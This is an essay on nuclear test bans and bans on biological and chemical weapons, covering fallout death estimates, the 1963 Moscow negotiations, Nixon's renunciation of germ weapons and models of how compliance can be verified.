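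| Assumption changed | Victims of carbon-14 per megaton |
|---|---|
| None | 6,600 |
| 10 billion people instead of 30 billion | 2,200 |
| Every harm on his list counted in full | about 13,000 |
| Only the first 100 years counted | about 80 |
| Later figures for dose and cancer risk | about 3,000 to 12,000 |
| Doses this small do no harm | 0 |

The estimated harm depends little on the physics and mostly on how small doses act and on whether people thousands of years from now count as much as people today. Most of the harm in Sakharov's own lifetime would have come from strontium and caesium, but he explicitly defended treating future people equally. He wrote that the moral difficulty was that they were defenceless and that nobody could ever prove radiation had caused a particular death.

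In 1990, von Hippel checked the estimate and found that Sakharov's total dose was about four times too high, largely because a population of 30 billion now looked implausible, and that his risk per unit of dose was about six times too low, so the errors nearly cancel. Hereditary damage, which Sakharov started from, is the part of his estimate that has held up worst. Researchers who followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the best-studied population, have not been able to demonstrate it in the survivors' children, while the risk of cancer has turned out to be considerably higher than he thought.

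### What Teller and Strauss answered

Hardly anyone in the West noticed Sakharov's article, and the American defenders of testing were answering Pauling and others who made similar arguments. Strauss's commission announced in 1955 that all the tests so far had given the average American about as much radiation as one chest X-ray. In a 1958 book, the physicist Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of hydrogen bombs, and his colleague Albert Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight. Teller also held that nobody had shown that such small doses did any harm.

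This was a fair description of one person's risk. UNSCEAR puts the total dose from atmospheric testing, added up over everyone who will ever receive it, at about 30 million person-sieverts (the average dose multiplied by the number of people). Today's 8 billion people receive roughly 16 million person-sieverts from natural sources every year, so the total dose from the tests, spread over thousands of years, is about the same as two years of natural radiation at today's population.

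Sakharov replied that fallout's victims were in addition to any harmed by natural radiation, and that some of them lived in neutral countries. He pointed out that two world wars had added less than 10% to the century's death rate without making war normal. He also rejected a comparison with car accidents, since cars make people better off and someone is legally responsible when a driver is careless. Fallout from a test harms people however carefully the engineers do their work, and most of those it harms get nothing in return. His argument applies to any risk imposed on the whole world, and showing that the risk to each person is small does not answer it.

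Teller's other answer impressed President Eisenhower more. He argued that with further testing, American laboratories could build "virtually clean" bombs that got nearly all their energy from fusion and so left hardly any strontium-90. Von Hippel credits this argument with turning Eisenhower against a test ban. But a Soviet physicist, Ovsei Leipunskii, pointed out in 1957 that fusion also releases neutrons. Sakharov calculated that a pure fusion bomb of the kind he considered releases about as many neutrons for its energy as an ordinary atomic bomb, and so makes about as much carbon-14. Clean bombs would therefore have removed nearly all the strontium-90, which people could find in their children's teeth, but not the carbon-14, which would do most of the damage.

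Sakharov had no more success with his own government. He helped design the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961 at about 50 megatons. He estimated that the test would harm half a million people. When he argued to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that some of the planned tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev told him that such decisions were not a scientist's business. Khrushchev believed the tests mattered to Soviet deterrence.

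### Estimates of the deaths

The estimates published since then range from about 400,000 to more than 4 million, mostly because researchers counted different things. *Radioactive Heaven and Earth*, a 1991 study by the US-based Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), estimated that fallout would have caused 430,000 cancer deaths by the year 2000, and 2.4 million in all. Almost all of the later deaths would come from carbon-14. In 2000 SCOPE, an international scientific committee, estimated 1.5 million deaths over the next 10,000 years.

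The latest estimate is in *Is it Safe?*, a study for the charity Norwegian People's Aid edited by Casey-Maslen and Østern (2025). The physician Tilman Ruff, a founder of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, wrote the chapter on health. The SCOPE figure stops at 10,000 years, which is less than two half-lives of carbon-14. Ruff extends it and gets about 2 million cancer deaths. The study estimates that a quarter of them have already happened. AFP's *'They poisoned us'* (2026) gave a total of at least four million premature deaths. That total includes deaths from heart attacks and strokes, which Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* puts at a similar number to the cancer deaths. Scientists are less sure about the deaths from heart attacks and strokes, because the evidence that very low doses damage the heart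 is newer and more limited than the evidence on cancer.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| IEER | Cancer deaths up to 2000 | 430,000 |
| SCOPE | Cancer deaths over 10,000 years | 1.5 million |
| IEER | Cancer deaths, all time | 2.4 million |
| Casey-Maslen and Østern | Cancer deaths, all time | at least 2 million |
| von Hippel | Serious illness from carbon-14, fatal or not | 1.3 to 5.2 million |
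| AFP | Deaths from cancer and other diseases | at least 4 million |

IEER and SCOPE started from nearly the same dose, 30 million person-sieverts. Their estimates of total deaths differ mainly because IEER's implies about 8 deaths per 100 person-sieverts and SCOPE's implies 5. Ruff thinks both are too low. He cites a study of 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Their extra risk of solid cancers per unit of dose was 50% higher than that of adult male survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, even though the workers received their doses slowly. But the two results are statistically compatible, so the study is weaker evidence for a higher figure than it is against the old assumption that slow doses do less harm.

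The deeper disagreement is about whether to estimate deaths by multiplying very low doses by very large populations at all. UNSCEAR advised against it in 2012 because nobody has directly observed the effect of such doses. The estimates of millions of deaths depend on the usual assumption that risk falls in a straight line with dose all the way to zero. If risk falls faster than that, the true number could be a small fraction of the published one. Waiting won't settle the question, because these cancers are spread among billions of ordinary ones and have no distinguishing mark. Von Hippel accepts the estimate of millions but says that statisticians will never be able to detect the deaths. He also points out that the usual estimates ignore the carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil, which is diluting the carbon-14.

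### Children exposed before birth

Economists have tried to get around this by looking for harm that should appear in one narrow group at a predictable time. The cerebral cortex grows very quickly between the eighth and fifteenth weeks after conception, and atomic bomb survivors exposed to radiation in the womb during those weeks had a much higher risk of severe mental disability. If small doses cause similar but milder damage, children who were at that stage during a month of heavy fallout should do slightly worse than children who were not.

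Black and colleagues tested this on Norwegians born from 1956 to 1966. Norway is wet, lies close to the Soviet Arctic test site and had 13 stations measuring radioactivity, which the American and British militaries had wanted for monitoring Soviet tests. The economists used each child's town and month of birth to estimate the fallout there in each month of the pregnancy. They then compared children born in the same town at different times, allowing for anything that affected the whole country in a given month. For men, they had scores from the intelligence tests that nearly all Norwegian conscripts take at about 18.

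Only exposure in the third and fourth months of pregnancy had a consistent effect, and those were the months in which medical research predicted one. A one-standard-deviation increase in radioactivity on the ground was associated with a fall of 0.02 standard deviations in test scores, and the same increase in the air with a fall of 0.06, or about one IQ point. Heavier ground fallout in those months was also associated with about 0.1 years less schooling for women and 0.08 for men, and with slightly lower earnings at 35 for both. The effects remained when the economists compared brothers and when they accounted for rainfall. There was no consistent effect on height. The sons of affected men also scored lower, with a drop about 60% as large as their fathers', and Black and colleagues (2019) kept this result in the published version.

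The study by Black and colleagues is well designed and its effects are believable in size, but the doses are a problem. It quotes an estimate that people in Bergen received about 23 millisieverts a year from fallout in the 1960s, while UNSCEAR estimates that the world average peaked at around 0.1 in 1963. Even a very rainy city should not differ from the average by a factor of two hundred, so either the Bergen figure is wrong or the results are of little use for judging the doses that most people received. The effects were also significant only in the three most exposed fifths of the sample, which would fit either harm that rises in proportion to dose or harm that begins above a threshold.

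The economists also assume that Norwegians knew too little about fallout for stress to explain the result. That assumption is doubtful, because in April 1957 Norwegian radio broadcast Albert Schweitzer's appeal against nuclear tests from Oslo, and listeners in many countries heard it. Still, general worry would not obviously do damage in only two months of a pregnancy.

Almond, Edlund and Palme (2009) found something similar in Sweden after Chernobyl. In *Chernobyl's Subclinical Legacy*, they examined the records of 562,637 people and found that those in the womb during the accident did worse in school, with the largest effect for those 8 to 25 weeks after conception. Giaccherini and Kopinska (2025), in *Fallout and health*, report more thyroid disorders among Italian women exposed to Chernobyl's fallout in the womb or in early childhood. These studies support the Norwegian one only indirectly,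 because reactor fallout has a different mix of substances from bomb fallout.

Deaths are harder to study in this way. In *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, Meyers (2021) compared fallout from the Nevada tests of 1951 to 1958 in each US county with changes in death rates. His early results suggested about as many deaths as at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That is hard to reconcile with IEER's estimate of 430,000 deaths worldwide from all tests by 2000, because his figure covers only American deaths from the Nevada tests over about two decades. Either the radiation biologists' estimates are far too low or something else was changing death rates in the counties in the path of the fallout at the same time.

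All of these results came decades after the PTBT. In 1963 the negotiators had fallout measurements, the cases of the exposed Marshall Islanders, the death of the Lucky Dragon's radio operator, and disputed estimates of harm calculated by multiplying small individual risks by large populations.

### Biological weapons

In 1972, nobody had evidence of harm from biological weapons comparable to the evidence on fallout. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War had killed many people, but little about them was public in the West, and they were attacks on an enemy. British anthrax trials had made Gruinard, a small Scottish island, unsafe to visit, and it stayed closed until 1990. No state's biological weapons programme was known to have made people ill on the other side of the world, so a UN committee had nothing to measure and parents had no samples to send to a laboratory.

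In 1967 about 5,000 American scientists petitioned President Johnson about chemical and biological weapons. The event that most alarmed the American public came in 1968, when nerve gas, a chemical weapon, killed thousands of sheep near an army test site in Utah. The best-known figure for germs was a forecast from 1970, when a group of experts for the World Health Organization estimated that 50 kilograms of anthrax, released upwind of a large city, could kill about 100,000 people.

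The BWC, which opened for signature in 1972, shows that a ban on a globally imposed risk can come without a measured harm. It is harder to tell how much measurement helped the PTBT, because testing also declined or continued for reasons unrelated to fallout in milk or teeth. The best evidence that it helped is the treaty's exemption for underground tests whose debris stays inside the testing country. The exemption roughly separates out the tests whose fallout other countries could find in their own rain, although it also covers the tests that were hardest for the other side to detect.

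## What the signatories gave up

The PTBT left its three original parties free to keep improving their bombs underground, and the United States renounced biological weapons more than two years before it signed the BWC. Both facts fit the cynical view that states ban only what they hardly need. If the cynics are right, the two treaties are poor evidence that states will give up something valuable because it endangers everyone. Whether they are right depends on how much a state believes it loses by giving up the activity, after counting any substitute it still has. Officials argued about that loss before both treaties, and much of what they wrote is now public.

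### The Moscow talks of July 1963

The partial ban was an American idea that the Soviet Union had refused for four years. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, traces it from Eisenhower's offer in 1959 through two more by Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev wanted to ban all tests or none. Because underground tests are hard to tell from earthquakes, the two Western governments wanted inspections on Soviet soil to enforce a full ban. According to an official history in the LBJ Library (2025), in April 1963 they wanted seven a year and Khrushchev offered two or three.

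On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev accused the West of using inspections to spy and called for a ban covering only the atmosphere, space and the sea, where nobody would need inspectors. On 15 July, he met Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, and Macmillan's, Lord Hailsham, in Moscow. They first asked for a complete ban, but he withdrew even the few inspections he had offered. When they suggested safeguards against spying, he said it reminded him of a cat promising to eat the mice and leave the bacon alone. Ten days later, the envoys and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had finished the text.

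Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Harriman and Hailsham said they would have to consult their allies, and the idea appeared only in the communiqué. The withdrawal clause was harder to agree on. Harriman's draft let a party leave because of other states' nuclear explosions, and Washington was thinking of China. Gromyko refused to mention explosions, possibly because it would have looked as if the Americans were pressing Moscow to deal with the Chinese. They settled on "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty, which could hardly mean anything but nuclear explosions, and the White House thought this would satisfy the Senate.

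### What the three leaders wanted

Kennedy mainly feared the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said he could imagine a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. China worried him most, and he told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev ignored the hints and argued that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had the bomb.

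Kennedy's arms control agency thought that even a complete test ban would do little to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, though it would make other measures easier to agree on. The treaty was a weaker obstacle still because it allowed underground tests. In April 1964 an American intelligence committee found that neither geology nor cost would keep a new nuclear state from testing underground, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2013) published.

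Khrushchev worried about a West German bomb and an American plan for a nuclear-armed fleet that West Germany would help crew. He was also quarrelling with Mao. Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate on an emotional subject. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would let Moscow "call [Beijing] to account" after China's first test. The CIA thought that calmer relations in Europe would also help Khrushchev cut defence spending. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

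Macmillan had pressed for a settlement longest, and by then Britain had little to lose. British governments had quietly resisted a ban until 1958, by which time Britain had tested its first hydrogen bombs and the US Congress had approved closer nuclear cooperation. Macmillan then became an advocate. In December 1961 he complained to Kennedy in Bermuda of the "risks" and "waste" of the arms race and urged him to appeal to Khrushchev directly.

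### What the American military obtained

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, argued in April 1963 that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. Their public opposition would have defeated the treaty in the Senate. Kennedy won their support with four promises, which officials called safeguards. The government would run a full programme of underground tests, keep the weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its instruments for detecting foreign explosions. The State Department's *August 1963*, an index of official documents, lists a statement of 12 August in which the Chiefs noted their concerns but supported ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

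Burr and Montford estimate that by 1993, when Congress ended the programme, the United States had spent between $1.6 billion and $3 billion on keeping ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. It never used them to do so, but it would hardly have spent that much if it had thought such tests worthless.

American officials disagreed about how much they were giving up. In 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of bomb by the end of the year. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told Kennedy that a complete ban would probably favour the United States because it would preserve this lead. But British and American experts at the Bermuda meeting, held between those two assessments, had warned that the Soviet Union could gain the overall advantage in two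 or three years, especially in missile defence, if the United States did not test in the atmosphere.

Both sides then carried out enormous test series in 1961 and 1962, and having fresh results by the summer of 1963 must have made stopping easier. But some things remained hard to learn underground, such as how a fireball interferes with radar, so in 1972 the Pentagon monitored French tests in the Pacific under the code name NICE DOG. The State Department objected that watching so closely amounted to taking part, which the PTBT forbids, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, overruled it. The 1973 plan included a radar experiment through the mushroom cloud, using helicopters.

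### Testing moves underground

The United States carried out its first fully contained underground test in 1957. By August 1963 it had set off more than a hundred bombs underground, while the Soviet Union had set off two. The exemption for underground tests therefore benefited the Americans more at first, but both countries used it heavily. In the next table, "open" tests are those in the atmosphere, in space or under water.

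| State | Open tests before the PTBT | Open tests after it | Underground tests, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 0 | 815 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 496 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 160 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| Total | 459 | 69 | 1,517 |

The three original parties conducted 455 open tests before the treaty and none after it. All the open tests after 1963 were French or Chinese. The National Security Archive gives 331 American and 221 Soviet atmospheric tests before the treaty, but those figures appear to include underground ones.

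The parties to the PTBT gave up very little in the arms race, since testing as a whole sped up after the treaty. Older counts, which miss some secret tests, list 499 explosions of every kind in the eighteen years before the treaty and 436 in the ten years after it, a rise from about 28 a year to 44.

Moving tests underground took money and skill. When France was considering the move in 1973, its ambassador in Peru said it would add over a million dollars to the cost of the tests, while the State Department estimated 15 to 20 million. Even the higher figure was small for a nuclear weapons programme. Skill may have been the larger obstacle, since a Chinese official told American diplomats in 1980 that his country had to test in the atmosphere until it learned to test underground. For a state without that skill, the PTBT was close to a complete ban on testing.

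### Leaks across borders

An underground explosion sometimes cracks the ground above it and releases radioactive gas and dust, which is called venting. The PTBT bans underground explosions that spread "radioactive debris" across a border, but the negotiators never agreed on what that term covered. The Soviet Union held that it covered only particles, while the United States held that it also covered gases.

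The first serious case came on 15 January 1965, when the US Air Force collected debris from a Soviet test in the Far East. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and said it might have been an accident. Six days later Dobrynin more or less denied that any debris had left the country, and Rusk replied that it clearly had.

American tests leaked too. In April 1966 a radioactive cloud from Nevada drifted towards the Midwest, and a local dairy herd had to stop grazing for a while. The worst American leak came from the Baneberry test in December 1970. The cloud rose to 8,000 feet, radiation reached a camp where hundreds of people worked, and Canada detected particles on its side of the border. When Dobrynin first raised the leak, an American official handed him a note about Soviet leaks from the same month. The United States then stopped underground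 testing for six months and worked hard on containment. The Soviet government, which faced less public pressure, made no comparable effort, and by December 1971 American officials had counted six Soviet leaks in a year.

Neither government wanted to argue about venting in public. In 1967 Dobrynin asked the Americans to stop raising the subject, saying that somebody might exploit the incidents to undermine the treaty. In 1971 a State Department official told a British diplomat that the "existing gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents" suited both superpowers. The United States still protested in private. It wanted a record to show Congress and an answer to any Soviet propaganda, and it hoped cleaner Soviet tests would reduce opposition to all nuclear testing. After several very large Soviet tests leaked in 1975, Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, rejected a proposal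 to protest in his name. The United States acknowledged its secret protests only in May 1986, after the Chernobyl accident.

These leaks released a tiny fraction of what the open tests had, so the treaty still achieved most of its public health benefit. But each government put up with the other's breaches for two decades because it wanted to keep testing, and a scandal over fallout could have threatened that.

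### Why 1963

Historians disagree about why the leaders reached an agreement. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives much of the credit to the protest movement against fallout and the bomb. Others emphasise the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both leaders into improving relations. A third group points to concern about the spread of nuclear weapons. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement that kept nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The National Security Archive finds that American motives shifted over time. Fallout and limiting Soviet progress were central at first, but officials linked a test ban to the spread of nuclear weapons from the start.

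Concern about fallout explains the treaty's terms better than its timing. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted essentially the same ban he had rejected the previous August, and the public had feared fallout for years before that. The missile crisis only partly explains the timing, since he was still refusing a partial ban in spring 1963. In June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University, promising not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. By July Khrushchev's quarrel with China was also public, and a Chinese delegation was in Moscow attacking his policies while Harriman negotiated.

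But public opinion had already made open testing politically damaging. In 1954 Eisenhower complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Before the tests of 1962 Kennedy worried that somebody would photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada, and he wanted the Nevada test left until the end of the series. Khrushchev told Harriman and Hailsham that a ban in three environments would meet the demands of world opinion. Testing remained as useful to the armed forces as before, but the protesters made it more embarrassing to politicians and therefore easier to give up.

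### Nixon's review of biological weapons

The American decision to give up biological weapons fits the cynical view better. In May 1969, while Congress was asking about accidents and budgets, the Nixon administration began reviewing all American chemical and biological weapons. Officials from several departments reported in November, and the declassified record shows three main considerations.

Germs were doubtful battlefield weapons because a general could not rely on them to work at a chosen place and time. Soldiers infected with anthrax or tularemia, two bacterial diseases that the Americans had turned into weapons, can go on fighting for days before they fall ill. Sunlight kills many germs, and a change of wind can carry a cloud back over the troops who released it. Germs might still have worked against a city. In trials near Johnston Island in the Pacific during the 1960s, aircraft sprayed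 germs upwind of vessels carrying caged monkeys and infected many of the animals.

The United States could also deter a germ attack with its nuclear weapons. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled the president asking what good germs were as a deterrent when he would never use them, and adding, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." A country without nuclear weapons could not have reasoned this way.

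Some advisers feared that poorer countries would want biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, warned that these weapons could give many states a cheap way to kill on a scale that only the nuclear powers could then afford, and that American work on them would help show others how to make them. By this argument, the United States would gain from giving up the weapons if that made other states less likely to want them.

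The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep at least some of the biological weapons programme, but Nixon decided against them. On 25 November 1969 he renounced biological weapons, limited research to defence and ordered officials to plan the disposal of the stocks. He extended the renunciation to toxins the following February. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation, and American forces went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

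Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Such epidemics would be a risk imposed on everyone, but the American stockpile consisted mainly of agents that rarely or never spread from person to person, so the danger to the rest of the world was probably only a supporting argument for giving up the weapons.

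Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons were worth so little that the United States could give them up without a treaty, like a state in the testing game with almost nothing to gain from a test. It wanted a treaty mainly to bind everyone else.

### The British proposal and the Soviet reversal

Governments had been making no progress in talks on chemical and biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol had covered together. In August 1968 Fred Mulley, a British Foreign Office minister, proposed in the Geneva disarmament committee that they negotiate a ban on biological weapons first. Armies had used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, and several still kept large stocks, so they would want strict checks before giving it up. Few, if any, relied on biological weapons. Britain had ended its own offensive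 biological programme in the 1950s and had a nuclear deterrent.

The Soviet Union, its allies and many neutral states objected that a separate treaty on biological weapons would make chemical weapons look acceptable. The objection had some force while the United States was spraying chemicals in Vietnam. The Soviet delegation dropped it on 30 March 1971.

Moscow's reasons are less well documented than Nixon's. The change fitted the Soviet leadership's search for better relations with the West, and a joint ban could not be agreed as long as Washington insisted on keeping its chemical weapons. The treaty would also have no inspectors, and Soviet diplomats later said the defence ministry was willing to let them sign because nobody would be able to check whether the country complied. The two superpowers then agreed on a text that left out a British provision for the UN Secretary-General to investigate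 alleged germ attacks. To reassure the objectors, the parties promised in Article IX to go on negotiating about chemical weapons.

### Chemical weapons

Those negotiations took another two decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997, with an inspectorate. Its parties gave up weapons they owned in bulk. Russia and the United States declared nearly 70,000 tonnes of chemical agent between them. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

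Chemical weapons had lost much of their value to Washington by then. For years the United States had insisted on keeping 2% of its stock until every state with chemical weapons had joined, and on the right to retaliate in kind. President George H. W. Bush dropped both demands in May 1991, a few months after American forces had defeated a chemically armed Iraqi army without using chemical weapons themselves. In 1969 Nixon's officials had treated chemical and biological weapons separately because they thought they might need the chemical ones. The ban on chemical weapons came when later officials no longer thought so, although it still required a large and expensive disarmament.

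### The comprehensive test ban

The CTBT went further than the PTBT because it banned nuclear tests everywhere, including underground. The weapons laboratories had to rely on computer simulations and on experiments with plutonium that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. President Clinton offered the American military safeguards much like Kennedy's, including money for the laboratories and readiness to resume testing. This time, in 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

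Forty-four named states must ratify the CTBT before it takes effect, and nine of them have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* reported that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

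Although the CTBT is not in force, most of the nuclear powers have behaved as if it were. AP reports fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, six of them by North Korea. The United States last tested in 1992. This restraint is the best evidence in either field that states will stop something their armed forces value, since the Joint Chiefs and the laboratories had for decades defended underground testing as essential. But the states that stopped had already carried out dozens or hundreds of tests, and they kept their weapons.

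The restraint is now in doubt. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests and said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests the weapons, and that it uses many methods. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, has since called it "too optimistic" to rule out renewed testing.

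So far the threats have not led to a known nuclear explosion. In *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association 2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed it was still exploring its options. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026).

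The main argument against American tests is that other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. McNamara used this argument in 1962, and the experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* agreed with it. The United States has tested most, so it has the most to lose if everyone starts again. This favours a ban only as long as American leaders believe their rivals are observing it, so Trump's accusations matter more than his order.

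### Did they hardly need what they gave up?

The strongest evidence against the cynical view comes from the Soviet Union. Like the United States, it had a nuclear deterrent, and its scientists knew as much about wind and incubation periods as the Americans did. Yet after signing the BWC it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Soviet leaders thought a weapon that seemed nearly useless in Washington was worth a great deal of money and risk. How much a government gives up by abstaining therefore depends on its judgement as well as on the weapon, and officials who think they lose little from a ban may wrongly assume that the other side also loses little.

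The cynical view that states give up only weapons they do not need can also become circular. If the only sign that a state did not need a weapon is that it gave the weapon up, no ban could count against the view. A fair test needs evidence from before the decision, and for the 1963 treaty that evidence is mixed. The Joint Chiefs thought atmospheric tests were essential, while McNamara thought the United States could do without them. For biological weapons, the American evidence points more clearly to low value, apart from the trials with monkeys.

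A ban can itself lower the value that states see in a weapon. An army that may not train with biological weapons has no units or careers that depend on them. After 1963 American laboratories learned to get from underground tests most of what had once required atmospheric ones, and thirty years later Congress stopped funding the ability to resume atmospheric testing. The United States had adapted to doing without atmospheric tests, though an observer in 1993 might have concluded that it had never needed them.

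The PTBT permitted underground tests, and Burr and Montford argue that by making them routine it helped both superpowers to develop their weapons. The laboratories built their methods, staff and budgets around underground testing, and their supporters cited these as reasons not to ban it too. When President Carter sought a complete ban in 1977, his defence secretary wanted another year and a half to finish the tests already planned. Air force advisers warned that without testing the weapons would become less reliable and skilled designers would leave. The negotiations stalled, and the United States went on testing for another fifteen years.

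## How compliance could be checked

The PTBT and the BWC both lack inspectors, but for different reasons. The PTBT did not need them because governments can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away. In 1972 nobody could recognise a biological weapons programme from that distance, and few officials believed that on-site inspectors would do much better.

### What else an inspector sees

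In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating does not fully explain why states rarely limit their weapons. A state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side in, and even a large inspectorate costs little compared with an arms race. But inspectors who can go anywhere also learn things unrelated to the agreement, such as how thinly a base is defended or how few shells are in store. Access that proves compliance may therefore help an enemy win a war, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off.

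Their model has two states in a dispute. One can try to build a weapon in secret, which would let it demand better terms. The other can watch and respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. If they reach an agreement, the first state refrains from arming and the second offers it a better settlement in return. The second state may watch only from outside, with spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Alternatively, the first state may admit inspectors, allow flights over its territory or report on its own activities.

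Let p be the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, c the cost of that work and G the gain from having the weapon. Let q be the chance that the other side notices a year's work that has not yet succeeded, and R what the cheat loses if the agreement ends. Once the weapon exists, everyone knows about it. If we ignore the model's discount for the future, the state keeps its word when

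(p + q(1 − p)) × R ≥ p × G − c

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10%, c is 1, G is 50 and R is 20. Cheating then gains the state 4 on average. Without monitoring, the average loss from cheating is only 2, so the state cheats. Complying becomes the better choice once q reaches about 11%. If the weapon's value, G, is 100 instead of 50, q has to be at least 39%. Monitoring does not have to be perfect, but it has to be better when the weapon is more valuable or quicker to build.

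Inspections can also reveal too much. The more the inspectors see, the better their own side would do in a war, and at some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose that in the second example this happens once inspections can detect 30% of secret work. The watching state needs to detect at least 39%, but the watched state cannot safely allow more than 30%, so they cannot reach an agreement.

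Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspectors could learn only whether the state was arming, the two sides could always find an agreement, however quickly the weapon could be built and however decisive it was. Good enough inspections would leave the watching state no more exposed to a sudden build-up than it would be without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

The model assumes that each side knows how much the other would gain by cheating, and that a state will respond when it detects cheating. Neither is always true. The superpowers detected each other's leaking underground tests for two decades and did little more than complain in private.

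### Battleships, missiles and Iraq

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three sets of negotiations, over arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. The negotiations between the world wars fit it best. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the naval powers agreed to limit large warships in 1922 and 1930 without inspectors. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. Britain refused to admit inspectors because it feared they would reveal how small its stocks were, and that France would then stop believing the British promise to defend it against Germany.

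Battleships were also very expensive, which gave the naval powers another reason to limit them. The evidence that inspections on land would have worked comes from the Allied supervision of Germany after 1919, and it is weaker than it looks. British and French officials thought the supervision effective, but Germany opened a secret flying school in the Soviet Union while it was still going on.

Cold War talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had become good at counting silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because the missiles it banned were small and moved on trucks. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, but dropped the demand when its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories. Under the final arrangement,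 inspectors watched a single missile plant with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

Coe and Vaynman attribute this success to both sides having come to see the trade-off as mild. The new sensor was part of the reason, but Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. If leaders who want an agreement tend to see less risk in inspections, the trade-off is partly a result of politics, and it is harder to tell whether the mild trade-off or the politics caused the agreement.

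Iraq is the most disputed case. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam's life, so anyone who investigated it would learn how to reach him. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials discussed this danger, which is good evidence that the trade-off between allowing inspections and protecting him mattered to them.

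Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened up and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is doubtful, because Iraq let inspectors into some of the palaces in the last months before the invasion, and the United States invaded anyway. Openness may not produce an agreement if the other side mainly wants to replace the government.

### Two questions about the technology

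Political scientists have since concluded that the severity of the trade-off depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need close access. If the technology is also widely used, that access will reveal a great deal that is unrelated to compliance.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
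|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Satellites can check the limits. | Warships. Outsiders can check the limits, or inspectors with restricted access can. |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Uranium enrichment. States accept close inspection. | Satellites that can approach other satellites, and modern biotechnology. States rarely agree on limits they can check. |

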